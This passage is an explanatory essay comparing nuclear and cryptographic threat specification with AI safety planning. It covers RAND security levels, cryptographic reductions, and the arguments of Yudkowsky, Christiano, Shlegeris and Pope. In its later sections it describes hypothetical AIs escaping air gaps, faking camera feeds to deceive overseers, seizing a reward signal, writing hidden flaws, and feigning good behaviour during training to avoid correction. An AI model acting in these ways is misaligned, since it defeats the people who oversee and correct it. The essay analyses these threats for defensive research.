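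The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about details of SL3 and much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some said a model could not be secure unless the number of people with access to its weights fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Much of the relevant evidence about the strongest attackers is secret, so it is unsurprising that experts disagree most about what would stop them. Even with a DBT, someone still has to settle on an answer.

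In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. It had 43 controls by June, and its goal is to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead.

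The task force behind this work wants American AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes current best practice as short of SL5 and predicts that, on the default path, AI will automate AI research before developers reach SL5.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post, rates the leading developers at roughly SL3. It recommends that they protect their riskier internal models at least well enough to stop the attackers in RAND's fourth category. These riskier models include those without safety restrictions and those that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

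RAND's labels for attackers may also go out of date, as the description "no coding experience" has. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. A criminal gang that belonged in the third category in 2024 might have some of the abilities of the fourth a few years later, without hiring anyone.

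The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to specify which threat actors their security measures address, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The code calls this statement a security goal. Following the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but developers can choose other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

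A security goal gives outsiders a claim they can check, which is why Carlini and colleagues said they wanted threat models. But the developer writes the goal, whereas a government writes a nuclear DBT, so outsiders also need to judge whether the developer has named strong enough attackers. Nuclear practice may offer some ideas for this. In a later study, RAND examined it and six other American security regimes for lessons about AI.

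### An AI agent as the insider

RAND's levels cover people stealing a model, but a model working inside a company can also be the untrusted insider that Shah and colleagues describe. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argued in October that companies should treat models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. This argument applies even to a model that is not malicious.

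Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised. The controls on what it can access and do should sit outside the model, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. He adds that more advanced models will need more advanced containment. His advice about where to put controls is sensible, but he doesn't say how capable an insider they must withstand, which is what a DBT is supposed to specify.

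Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its internal software, and a security officer tries to describe the agent using attributes from the IAEA's list:

| Attribute | Entry for the agent | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can read and change the company's software, but cannot reach its payroll | The company's decision |
| Tools | Programs the company has connected to it, and any it can write itself | The company's decision, and the agent's skill |
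| Number of copies | Up to 20 at once | The company's decision |
| Knowledge | Every document it can open, and whatever it learned in training | Company records for the documents; no full record of the rest |
| Skills | At least those it has shown in tests | Test results, which give only a minimum |

The officer could fill in a human insider's skills and knowledge largely from experience. Employees usually know their own department much better than others, have a few specialities and need to sleep. Experience with human insiders doesn't show where an AI agent's abilities end. Tests help, but an agent that fails a task may still succeed with better instructions or a new tool. The officer could enter "top 1% of skilled adults" as the agent's skill level, which is the level Shah and colleagues chose for their own plans. That entry would record what the company had prepared for, but the agent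 could exceed it.

The number of copies seems easier to specify, because the company decides how many to run. But past attackers are a poor guide to what 20 copies could do together. Human conspirators have to recruit one another, and anyone they approach might refuse or report them. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one is inclined to cause harm, the others may be as well.

Motive is even harder to assess. The IAEA recommends considering a DBT even for less dangerous targets when an attacker is highly capable and its intentions are unknown, or when threat information is too uncertain. Both conditions could apply to the agent, though the officer may be tempted to screen it out because it has behaved well so far.

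The rule about credible combinations of abilities works less well for the AI agent than for people. Officials can reject a description of a gang whose members are all experts in programming, law and accounting, because no such gang has ever existed. One AI model might have all this expertise and still be unable to carry a computer out of the building. Officials who judged credibility by past human attackers could easily leave out that combination. The model would also fit badly on RAND's scale, where each category of attacker has all the abilities of the categories below it.

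The description would also age quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months. At that rate of doubling, capabilities would grow at least eightfold in 12 months and about 23-fold in 18. The officer could assume a more capable agent from the outset, as the third of the five tasks permits, but could not work out from past attackers how much capability to add.

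Even the access entry is less certain than it looks. The company barred the agent from the payroll, but software enforces that decision, and the officer is supposed to ignore existing defences, including this software, when judging an attacker. The entry is wrong if the agent is skilled enough to get around the software, and the officer has only a minimum for the agent's skills.

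## Planning against every attacker within a mathematical limit: cryptography

The security officer could find only a minimum for the AI agent's skills. Cryptographers, who design codes and other protections for information, don't need to estimate the attacker's skill. They assume limits on what the attacker can reach and how much computing it can do, then try to show that no attack within those limits will work, including attacks nobody has thought of.

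For most of the field's history, cryptographers worked from known attacks, much as the makers of scenario lists do. Bellare and Rogaway (2005), in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, describe the older practice as a loop in which someone proposes a cipher, someone else finds an attack, the designer changes the cipher to stop that attack, and the search starts again. The designer never knows when the loop is finished, so a company has to ship its product at some point and hope that nobody finds another attack.

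Making a cipher more complicated doesn't reliably make it more secure. Arbital gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its designers added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the machine's wheels for a second round of substitutions. The reflector also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers a great deal.

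Ordinary software testing doesn't help much either. Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that no amount of unit testing, which checks a program's parts on sample inputs, will uncover a security vulnerability. A weak cipher can pass these tests because it still encrypts and decrypts every message correctly.

### The attacker knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, which *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists in English. Some are about convenience. For example, one person should be able to operate the system, and it should work with the telegraph. The one that cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle is that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay hidden. In the simplest case, the key is a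 short secret that the sender and receiver share.

An army can't easily hide a cipher machine that hundreds of units use, and it would need years to replace every machine, but it can change a key overnight. Petitcolas extends the point to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible source of failure, so a defender should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because the designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually. It also means that a defender facing a more capable attacker doesn't have to guess how long the attacker would need to work out the design. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep the details of a design basis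 threat secret.

### Secrecy against unlimited computing power

Shannon asked how secure a cipher could be if the enemy had unlimited time and manpower. This enemy is an unbounded adversary, with no limit on its computing power or cleverness, though it still has to work without the key. A cipher has perfect secrecy if an intercepted message leaves the enemy's beliefs exactly as they were. For every message M and every encrypted text E:

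P(M | E) = P(M)

Shannon's smallest example is a reply that can only be "yes" or "no". The sender and receiver flip a coin in advance to choose between two keys. Under key A, "yes" becomes 0 and "no" becomes 1. Under key B, they are the other way round. Suppose the enemy already thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer is "yes", and then intercepts a 0. Each answer had a 50% chance of producing a 0, so by Bayes' rule:

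P(yes | 0) = P(yes) × P(0 | yes) / P(0) = 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.7

The enemy still thinks the chance is 70%. A smarter enemy would do no better, because the 0 contains no information about the answer for anyone without the key.

The same trick protects longer messages if the sender uses a fresh coin flip for every binary digit, which cryptographers call a one-time pad. But the key then has to be as long as the message, and Shannon proved that no other design can avoid this without weakening the protection. After the enemy intercepts a text, every message must still seem possible to them, so for each message there must be some key that turns it into that text. Two messages can't share the same key, because the receiver would not know which one the sender meant, so there must be at least as many keys as messages.

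Suppose the laboratory's secret file is one gigabyte long and the staff want to send it to a partner. For perfect secrecy, someone must first carry a gigabyte of random digits to the partner by a safe route, and nobody may use those digits again. Widely used modern ciphers need a key of only 16 bytes, about 60 million times shorter. The staff could shorten the gigabyte key somewhat by compressing the file first, since Shannon showed that the key needs to be only as long as the information in the message, but it would still be far too long for anyone who sends a lot of data. Shannon thought perfect secrecy suited small sets of possible messages, or correspondence at the highest levels of command.

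Even this guarantee covers only what its definition includes. The one-time pad doesn't hide the length of the file, and an attacker who can change the encrypted text can change the decrypted file in predictable ways without reading it.

### Why a large number of keys is not enough

If the key is short, an unbounded adversary can usually find it by trying every key until a sensible message appears. The defender has to hope that this search would take a real adversary too long, and that no other attack is quicker.

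Shannon showed why the second condition matters. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter. People solve these ciphers as puzzles, even though there are about 4 × 10^26 possible pairings, or keys, and a machine trying a million a second would need trillions of years to test them all. If one letter makes up an eighth of the text, it probably stands for E, and that guess rules out most of the keys. In Shannon's example, counting the letters in a 200-letter text leaves only about one key in a trillion plausible.

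The number of keys therefore limits only one method of attack. Shannon concluded that a designer had to be sure that "no method whatever" would break the system easily. Many ciphers had resisted every known method until someone invented a new one. He suggested building a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious, but he couldn't yet make this idea precise enough to prove theorems about it.

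### A game with a referee

Cryptographers made security precise by replacing "impossible" with "impossible within a certain amount of computing". A bounded adversary may use any method, but only for a limited number of steps. For example, Bellare and Rogaway want to be able to claim that an attacker using t computing cycles has at most a t/2^200 probability of breaking the scheme. They point out that this claim contains nothing about how the attacker operates.

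It does need an exact meaning for "breaking the scheme", and cryptographers supply one by describing a game. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a handout for students, sets out a standard version, in which the attacker is a program and an imaginary referee holds the key:

1. The referee picks a key at random.
2. The attacker chooses some messages, and the referee returns them encrypted.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length.
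4. The referee flips a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result.
5. The attacker may request more encryptions, and then guesses which of the two messages the referee picked.

An attacker that guesses at random wins half the time, so its score is its distance from one half, which cryptographers call its advantage:

advantage = |P(attacker wins) − 1/2|

The handout explains why the definition has to be strict enough to let the attacker choose both messages and win the game just by telling them apart. Suppose a cipher hides everything about a message except whether the number that represents it is odd or even. If a general sends either "attack" or "retreat", the enemy can tell which, because "attack" written as computer text is an odd number and "retreat" is an even one. Nobody could list every property of a message that might matter to someone. But if a program could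 detect any such property from the encrypted message, it could win the game by choosing one message with the property and one without it. A cipher that defeats every feasible program therefore leaks none of these properties.

The game can also expose a bad design before anyone attacks it. If a cipher always turns the same message into the same text, the attacker can ask for the encryption of "yes" in step 2, name "yes" and "no" in step 3, and win every time by comparing the text it gets back with the one from step 2. To pass, a cipher has to add some randomness each time it encrypts.

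The security claim then has two numbers in it:

For every attacker that runs for at most t steps, advantage ≤ ε.

ε can't be zero, because an attacker can always guess the key. With a 128-bit key, one random guess gives the attacker an advantage of 1 in 2^129. *Relaxing Security*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example t = 2^120 and ε = 2^−40. At those values, an attacker that had performed 2^60 steps a second (about a billion billion) since the big bang would have an advantage of less than one in a trillion.

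### What a reduction proves

Nobody can examine every program an attacker might use, so cryptographers prove claims about every attacker indirectly, with a reduction. They show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes a reduction as a "wrapper" around a program that breaks the scheme, turning it into one that solves the hard problem.

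To send the laboratory's file, the staff share a 16-byte key with the partner instead of carrying over a gigabyte of random digits. A public program stretches the key into a gigabyte of digits that look random, which the staff use like a one-time pad. They use each key only once, so the attacker sees a single file encrypted with it and can't request other encryptions.

The staff now need a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no feasible method solves a certain problem. Here the problem is to tell a stretched string from a truly random one. They assume that, for any program running for at most t steps, the probability that it answers "stretched" is at most ε higher when the string is stretched than when it is random.

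Suppose someone has a program that wins the game against the laboratory's scheme with probability 1/2 + δ. The wrapper takes a mystery string, which may be stretched or random, and does the following:

1. It starts the attacker's program and collects the two messages that the program names.
2. It flips a coin to pick one, encrypts it with the mystery string and hands the result to the program.
3. It answers "stretched" if the program guesses correctly, and "random" if not.

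If the mystery string is truly random, the program is attacking a real one-time pad. Shannon's result shows that it can't do better than chance, so the wrapper outputs "stretched" exactly half the time. If the string is stretched, the program is attacking the laboratory's actual scheme, so the wrapper outputs "stretched" with probability 1/2 + δ. These probabilities differ by δ. The staff assumed that no such program could achieve a difference of more than ε, so δ is at most ε. The wrapper needs a few billion extra steps to handle a gigabyte, which is negligible if t is on the order of 2^100.

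The wrapper uses no information about how the attacker's program works, so the argument holds even if the program uses a method that no human would understand. Neither a list of attacks nor a description of the attacker's skill can support an argument this general.

Bellare and Rogaway admit that "provable security", the usual name for this approach, is a little misleading, because a reduction proves only that a scheme is secure if some other problem is hard. They divide the problems that cryptographers rely on into mathematical ones, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product, and puzzles that engineers built for the purpose, such as the ciphers that scramble short blocks of data. People trust both kinds mainly because many experts have attacked them for years and failed.

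Cryptographers still go through the old loop of proposal and attack, but only for a few problems that everyone can study, rather than for every new product. Bellare and Rogaway thought this worthwhile because, in their experience, most flaws arose when designers misused a good building block, and a reduction rules that out. But many schemes may depend on one assumption, and some assumptions have turned out to be false.

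### How the numbers work in practice

The first check on a short key is still how long an attacker would need to try them all. A 16-byte key has 128 binary digits, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 keys a second:

3.4 × 10^38 / 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years

That is roughly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, after about 400 times the age of the universe. Each extra binary digit in the key doubles the attacker's search but adds almost nothing to the defender's work, so here the weaker side can stay ahead. If an attacker ran a million times faster, like Vinge's prisoner with the slow captors, 20 more digits would restore the margin, because 2^20 is about a million. This calculation covers only an attacker who tries keys one by one, and the defender relies on the hardness assumption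 to rule out faster methods.

A reduction can also show how quickly a defence wears out. Bellare describes a theorem about a common way of attaching a tag to a message so that the receiver can tell whether anyone has altered it. If an attacker has seen q tagged messages, each n blocks long, its chance of forging a new tag is at most:

ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2^L

Here L is the number of binary digits in a block, and ε is the chance of telling the underlying cipher apart from a random function. For an older cipher with 64-digit blocks and messages of 16 blocks, the second term is about 1 in 24,000 after a million messages. After 100 million it is about 42%, and the guarantee is close to worthless. With 128-digit blocks, the term would still be less than one in a billion billion after 100 million messages. An operator can therefore decide in advance when to change the key. The makers of scenario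 lists also calculate probabilities, but theirs depend on estimates of what attackers will try.

At least one such proof has protected people from an attack that nobody had foreseen. In the 1990s, Bellare and Rogaway designed OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption with RSA, a widely used system based on multiplying large primes. They gave a proof that OAEP would resist attackers who could get other texts decrypted. Daniel Bleichenbacher later found an attack of this kind on the standard that web browsers were using. The attack did not work on OAEP, although Bellare and Rogaway had not thought of it, and the company behind the standard switched to OAEP.

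This example is encouraging, but the proof was weaker than it seemed. It treated one component as perfectly random, which no real component is. In 2001 Victor Shoup also found a gap in the argument. Other cryptographers then closed it for RSA, but until then OAEP's users had been protected partly by luck.

### What the definition fixes in advance

According to *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a definition must specify an attacker's access, power and goal. In the encryption game, the attacker can obtain encryptions but never sees the key. It can run for t steps and use any method to try to tell two messages apart.

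This is the main difference from a design basis threat, which must also describe the attacker's skill. In the encryption game, skill affects only which program the attacker produces, and the claim covers every program that runs for t steps, including the best one.

The handout raises the objection that a human codebreaker might use judgement and intuition that nobody could write down as a program, in which case a claim about programs would not cover that person. It answers that this is a philosophical question, and that modern ciphers are too complicated for anyone to attack without automation. The objection mostly disappears for an AI attacker, which is already a program whose steps can be counted.

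Access is harder to settle. Cryptographers assume that the key is safe on its owner's computer and leave other people to protect it there. Arbital notes that the best way to get a password is often to call someone and pretend to be from the IT department. The defender has to use other means to keep the attacker within the access that the definition allows, because an attacker who gets more access can succeed without winning the game.

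### A weak party that is safe against an all-powerful one

In the examples so far, a defender hides something from an attacker. Some of the same tools let a weak party question a much stronger one, even one with unlimited computing power, and catch it if it lies.

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives an example about graphs. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can turn it into the other. This is easy to check by eye with four dots, but with thousands there are far too many relabellings to try them all.

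Suppose a powerful prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic, and a verifier with an ordinary computer doesn't trust it. If the claim were that the graphs are the same, the prover could simply hand over the relabelling for the verifier to check. For the claim that they are different, nobody in 1991 knew of a short written proof that would always work. But the verifier can hold a conversation with the prover, known as an interactive proof. Each round has three steps:

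1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the shuffled copy to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the graph that the copy came from.
3. The verifier compares the reply with the coin, and rejects the claim if they differ.

If the graphs really are different, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. Suppose that in one graph the four dots form a chain, and in the other, one dot is joined to each of the remaining three. The prover only has to check whether any dot in the copy has three lines, because shuffling the labels doesn't change how many lines a dot has.

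If the prover is lying, the two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Suppose both are chains. A randomly shuffled copy of the first then looks exactly like a randomly shuffled copy of the second, with every arrangement equally likely. The copy contains no information about the coin, just as the intercepted 0 contained none about the answer, so the liar passes with probability one half whatever it does. The verifier flips a new coin each round, so the chance of passing 20 rounds is:

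(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million

Ten more rounds reduce the risk to about one in a billion. The verifier can make the risk as low as needed by playing more rounds, even if it can't solve the problem itself.

The prover's one remaining limit is that it can't see the coin. If it could look inside the verifier's computer, it would pass every round. The verifier must also choose randomly, because a prover could work out in advance how to answer a predictable verifier.

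Among protocols of this kind, Goldreich and colleagues distinguish proofs from "arguments", in which a liar with unlimited computing power might succeed but one with a feasible amount would not. Shannon's successors faced the same choice over encryption, between a guarantee against everyone and one that needs fewer resources or is more flexible but holds only against bounded adversaries.

AI researchers have followed this pattern in proposing oversight by debate, in which a person judges an argument between AI systems more capable than the person.

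### Specifying threats from AI in this way

The best reason to want such specifications for AI is that they don't depend on the defender's imagination. Someone who writes a list has to think of the attacks, and someone who writes a design basis threat has to judge what the attacker could do. Both tasks get harder as the attacker gets smarter. A proof about every program within a limit doesn't get harder, and the game with the two graphs shows that the gap in ability between the two sides can be enormous. The defender has to be right about the definition and the hardness assumption, but can publish both and let other people look for mistakes.

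Arbital adds that exact proposals are easier to criticise. Its example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that such an agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The designer of a vague proposal could have replied that it meant something else, but AIXI was an equation, so everyone could see that Hay was right.

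The main difficulty is that nobody has a formal definition of "harm" comparable to "the attacker read the message". Even secrecy took a long time to define. Shannon published a definition in 1949, but Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali didn't begin the work that led to the modern one until 1982. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* warns against relying on intuition about security, because people's intuitions differ. For shared-key encryption alone, it studies four definitions, each useful in a different situation.

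Those definitions at least concern something narrow. In the encryption game, the referee decides who won by comparing a guess with a coin flip. Suppose the laboratory's staff wanted to prove that their email assistant would never do harm, and one day it deleted a message from a supplier. Deleting an advertisement would help them, while deleting an unpaid invoice would harm them. If the message was an offer that one technician wanted to accept and another thought was a waste of money, the staff might disagree about whether deleting it was harmful. A referee would need a rule that settled every such case in advance, for every action the assistant could take. Larger harms are hardly easier to define, since even the leading expert definitions of "loss of control" differ.

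The staff could define a narrower property, for instance that the assistant never sends data outside the laboratory. They could state this exactly and perhaps prove it, and it would be useful. But the assistant could obey it and still delete the invoice. If the staff then added definitions for deleted invoices and each further harm they thought of, they would be writing a scenario list again.

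## Planning as if the AI could do anything

The laboratory's staff could prove a few narrow facts about their email assistant, but not that it would never do harm. The fourth claim on their list, that a defence stops every attack, looks even harder to prove, because no barrier holds against an attacker who can do anything. But AI developers, unlike banks and reactor operators, build the possible attacker themselves, so they can try to build an AI that never attacks.

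Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a catastrophe, they have written a program that in some sense "wanted" to hurt them, and only its ignorance or weakness was protecting them. The quotation marks are Yudkowsky's, and the argument is about what the program searches for, whether or not it has feelings.

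### A flaw even if the power never comes

Suppose programmers plan to watch their AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. The plan fails if a gain happens faster than a person can react. Even if such a fast gain seemed improbable, Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that notices its own new abilities and pauses until someone has approved their use. Nobody can be very confident about how powerful an advanced AI could become or how quickly it could act, so he doesn't want anyone's safety to depend on a guess about either.

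He also argues that a failure in an extreme case usually reveals a more general mistake. If NASA found that its code would blow up a rocket's engines whenever four planets lined up, the engineers would conclude that the code had a serious bug, even if the next line-up was a century away.

Everything fails under enough strain, so a design should be judged by the strain it could actually face. A bridge that would collapse under a thousand lorries is not badly designed if only fifty can fit on it. This reasoning applies better to an AI when its developers rely on a limit that no search could change, such as the speed of light. It is weaker for other limits, because an AI that searches for a way to do something harmful may find a way around the limit its developers were counting on.

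The test is also less demanding than its name suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that perhaps no AI could use unlimited power safely. An AI would pass if it noticed that something very strange had happened, saved its state to disk and stopped.

The omnipotence test is one application of what the security expert Bruce Schneier called a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or an attacker could make it fail. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ordinary paranoia, which he thinks is not enough. If a laboratory keeps a file of its staff's passwords, a merely paranoid administrator would put more locks on the file, while a better one would store each password only in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse, so that the laboratory no longer relies on the file never being stolen. In the same way, the test is meant to reduce reliance on assumptions about what an AI can't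 do.

### Barriers come second

The test is part of a broader rule in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* that developers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them. If developers disconnect an AI's computers to keep it off the internet, but the AI is looking for a way online, they are betting that they have thought of every route. The AI might, for instance, produce mobile phone signals by using its computer's memory in a certain pattern. Arbital adds that even this is a poor example of an unexpected route, since a person thought of it.

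Arbital recommends that developers first design an AI that would do nothing on the internet even if someone connected it, and then disconnect it anyway. Nuclear engineers build a concrete shell around a reactor in case the core melts, but they don't expect it to melt. Likewise, if an AI tries to escape, its developers should be astonished, even if the barriers hold, and should look for the assumption that failed.

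Yudkowsky's procedure therefore has two stages. The developers first assume that every barrier will fail, and look for a design that stays harmless or fails safely. Then they assume that this design has failed, and add barriers that could stop an AI with realistic abilities. He thinks it reasonable to estimate what the AI can do at the second stage, so scenario lists and capability descriptions are still useful then.

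Satya Nadella advises assuming from the start that a model is compromised, which puts barriers around the model ahead of work on the model itself. This is probably the right order for a company that uses someone else's model, because it can't redesign the model, but the developer can work on both the model and the barriers.

Yudkowsky also prefers permitting approved plans (whitelisting) to forbidding known bad ones (blacklisting). Suppose the laboratory's assistant has a list of forbidden actions, such as sending out the secret file and deleting invoices. A software update then accidentally gives it access to the laboratory's bank account. Nobody had thought to forbid bank transfers, so it may make one. If the assistant instead considered only the kinds of plan that the staff had approved, such as labelling and sorting messages, the new access would make no difference until they approved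 more kinds.

This removes the need to foresee every bad plan, but someone still has to decide which new plans are similar enough to the approved ones. Yudkowsky wants the AI to generalise conservatively. If the staff approved "label messages", the assistant might label a fraudulent invoice "urgent, pay today", which that approval would cover. A narrower rule would rule this out, but each added restriction makes the assistant less useful.

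### Christiano's search for a failure

Yudkowsky writes as if programmers choose what their program searches for. The developers of current AI systems have less control. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score on some task, and they don't fully understand what it has learned. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wants a training method that would be safe whatever the network learns. *My research methodology* (2021) explains how he looks for one.

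Christiano calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that method produces such an AI, or one that can't compete with AIs trained less carefully. The story doesn't have to be likely. If he finds such a story, he changes the method or looks for a new method.

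Christiano's first example is an AI that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each action it might take. People watch the predicted videos and score them, and the AI searches for plans that would score well. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people do. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't see and uses that influence to make the cameras show a false scene. The false scene looks better than any real future could, so the plan gets the highest score. Christiano doesn't need to know exactly how the AI would do this, just as a novice can expect to lose at chess without knowing which moves will beat them. He adds details, such as an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker, to check that the story is coherent.

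The next proposal gives the people AI assistants that point out what they missed. In Christiano's story against it, the AI learned to predict events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, through an enormous search. Nobody can break that search into pieces small enough for the assistants to handle, so they can't tell whether a plan would tamper with the cameras.

A third proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves. Christiano imagines an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off a computer inside the simulation, without ever learning how the atoms relate to anything people care about. This time he found a flaw in his story, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But a milder version of the problem remained, in which the AI's model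 is less detailed but still too alien for people to follow, so he went back to improving the proposal.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He thought even a failed search would probably identify some hard cases that explain why the problem is difficult. At best, he expected convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, along with some years in which people looked for a failure story and didn't find one. A lot of practical work would follow.

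Christiano's approach sounds like the cycle of proposal and attack that cryptographers went through before they had exact definitions, and he makes the comparison himself. Until AI researchers have similar definitions, a method that survives has been tested only against the failure stories people thought of. But the approach has an advantage over a list of scenarios, because one story can rule out a whole family of methods before anyone builds them.

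Christiano originally described egregious misalignment in the post as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky objected that it was the default result of optimising for almost anything. Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea. He argued that if opening a compressed file makes a computer record its owner's typing and send it to a stranger, that is a strange and extreme failure, even though carelessly written software may well allow it. He thought good programmers should be able to rule it out completely. But programmers already know how to write software that opens files safely, and Yudkowsky was objecting that nobody could yet write the equivalent for AI.

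### Reasons to assume the worst

Christiano assumes the worst because he wants a solution that works in general. Other people have different reasons, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks people often confuse these reasons with one another. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, he separates cases where something is optimising against the defender from cases where most of the possible outcomes happen to be bad.

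Suppose there are 1,000 ways to get the laboratory's secret file, and the staff block 990 of them. If a hostile assistant can consider all 1,000, it will pick one of the ten still open rather than choose at random, so blocking 99% of the routes has gained the staff almost nothing.

Now suppose that the staff are training an assistant, and the process is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 possible assistants, ten of which are hostile. The chance of getting a hostile one is 1%. If better training data reduces the ten to five, the risk halves. Training doesn't select for hostile assistants, so the risk depends on how common they are. Shlegeris admits that he had been confusing these two cases until shortly before he wrote the post.

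The risk of losing the file to a hostile assistant combines the two:

P(loss) = P(training produces a hostile assistant) × P(it finds an open route | it is hostile)

In the example, the first factor is 1%. The second depends on how well the assistant searches. If it tried ten of the 1,000 routes at random, it would find an open one about 10% of the time. With 100 tries, that rises to about 65%, and an assistant that considered every route would always find one. Blocking most routes therefore helps against a weak attacker but hardly at all against a very strong one. Better training reduces the first factor however strong the assistant is, as long as its strength doesn't itself make hostility more likely.

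Shlegeris gives several other reasons for planning around bad cases. A cryptographer may assume that someone reads every message, without believing it, because a solution to that problem also works in easier situations. Someone may also work on bad scenarios because that is where effort helps most. If the chance of success, P, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people make progress, then a little progress raises it in proportion to:

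P × (1 − P)

This is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, but only about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same progress is worth about 25 times more at 50%. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than expected, and one who thinks it is very likely should work on worlds that are better than expected. Some people also work through many unlikely failures, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels training data, because a hundred of them might add up to a serious risk.

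Each of these reasons calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. The cryptographer can agree and still plan for it. Someone who believes that most possible AIs are bad has to disagree and argue about what proportion are bad. Someone facing an intelligent opponent can agree that the action is unlikely to be picked at random, but reply that the opponent is looking for actions like it. The critic would then have to show that there is no such opponent, that no such action exists, or that the opponent could never find it.

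### Whether training is an adversary

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks developers face no such adversary during training. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He considers childrearing an important comparison for training an AI, and people don't raise children with a security mindset. Unlike a burglar, who studies the locks and changes his plan, the mathematics of training doesn't react to what developers do. Pope accepts that a hostile AI would be an adversary once it existed, but he thinks that until then developers should study how training works as they would any other natural process.

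*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers can be in an adversarial position even if nobody wishes them harm. They always rely on assumptions about the data, the training process and what the AI will learn. A superintelligence is by definition better than they are at learning what is true. If one of their assumptions is false, the AI may learn this, or something that follows from it, before they do. They would then be safer with an AI that learned less well, so its ability works against them.

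In the post's example from biology, Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. In some groups, the adults ate more eggs and larvae, rather than breeding less as a hopeful observer might have expected. Selection led to a solution the observer didn't want, even though no malice was involved.

In another example, developers train an AI to write software by rewarding code that performs well and penalising any security flaws they find. Eventually, the AI writes a program with a flaw they can't detect, and they give it full marks. According to the post, this teaches the AI to write flaws they can't see.

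This is a good answer to the claim that developers need to worry only about hostile systems, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI will exploit every false assumption. Code with an undetected flaw scores the same as clean code, so training favours it only if the flaw brings some advantage, such as a program running faster without a security check. The insects are also a mixed example. Some of Wade's other groups did become less fertile, and some took longer to mature, so the results included the outcome the observer hoped for. Shlegeris says that when nobody is optimising against the defender, the question that matters is how often each kind of result occurs.

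A commenter on the post pointed out that a false assumption about a nuclear reactor can cause a disaster without the reactor understanding anything. An intelligent system might also know that an assumption was false and do nothing about it. The author answered that the argument was about assumptions concerning the learner itself, such as the assumption that an AI trained to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans, which is a considerably narrower claim.

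Pope's comparison with childrearing has a weakness too. Parents start out far more capable than their children and can rely on a shared human nature that they didn't have to design. Developers of a superintelligence would have neither advantage. His boundary is also hard to locate in practice. A hostile AI that emerged halfway through training could behave well until training ended to avoid correction, leaving the developers unaware that they had an adversary.

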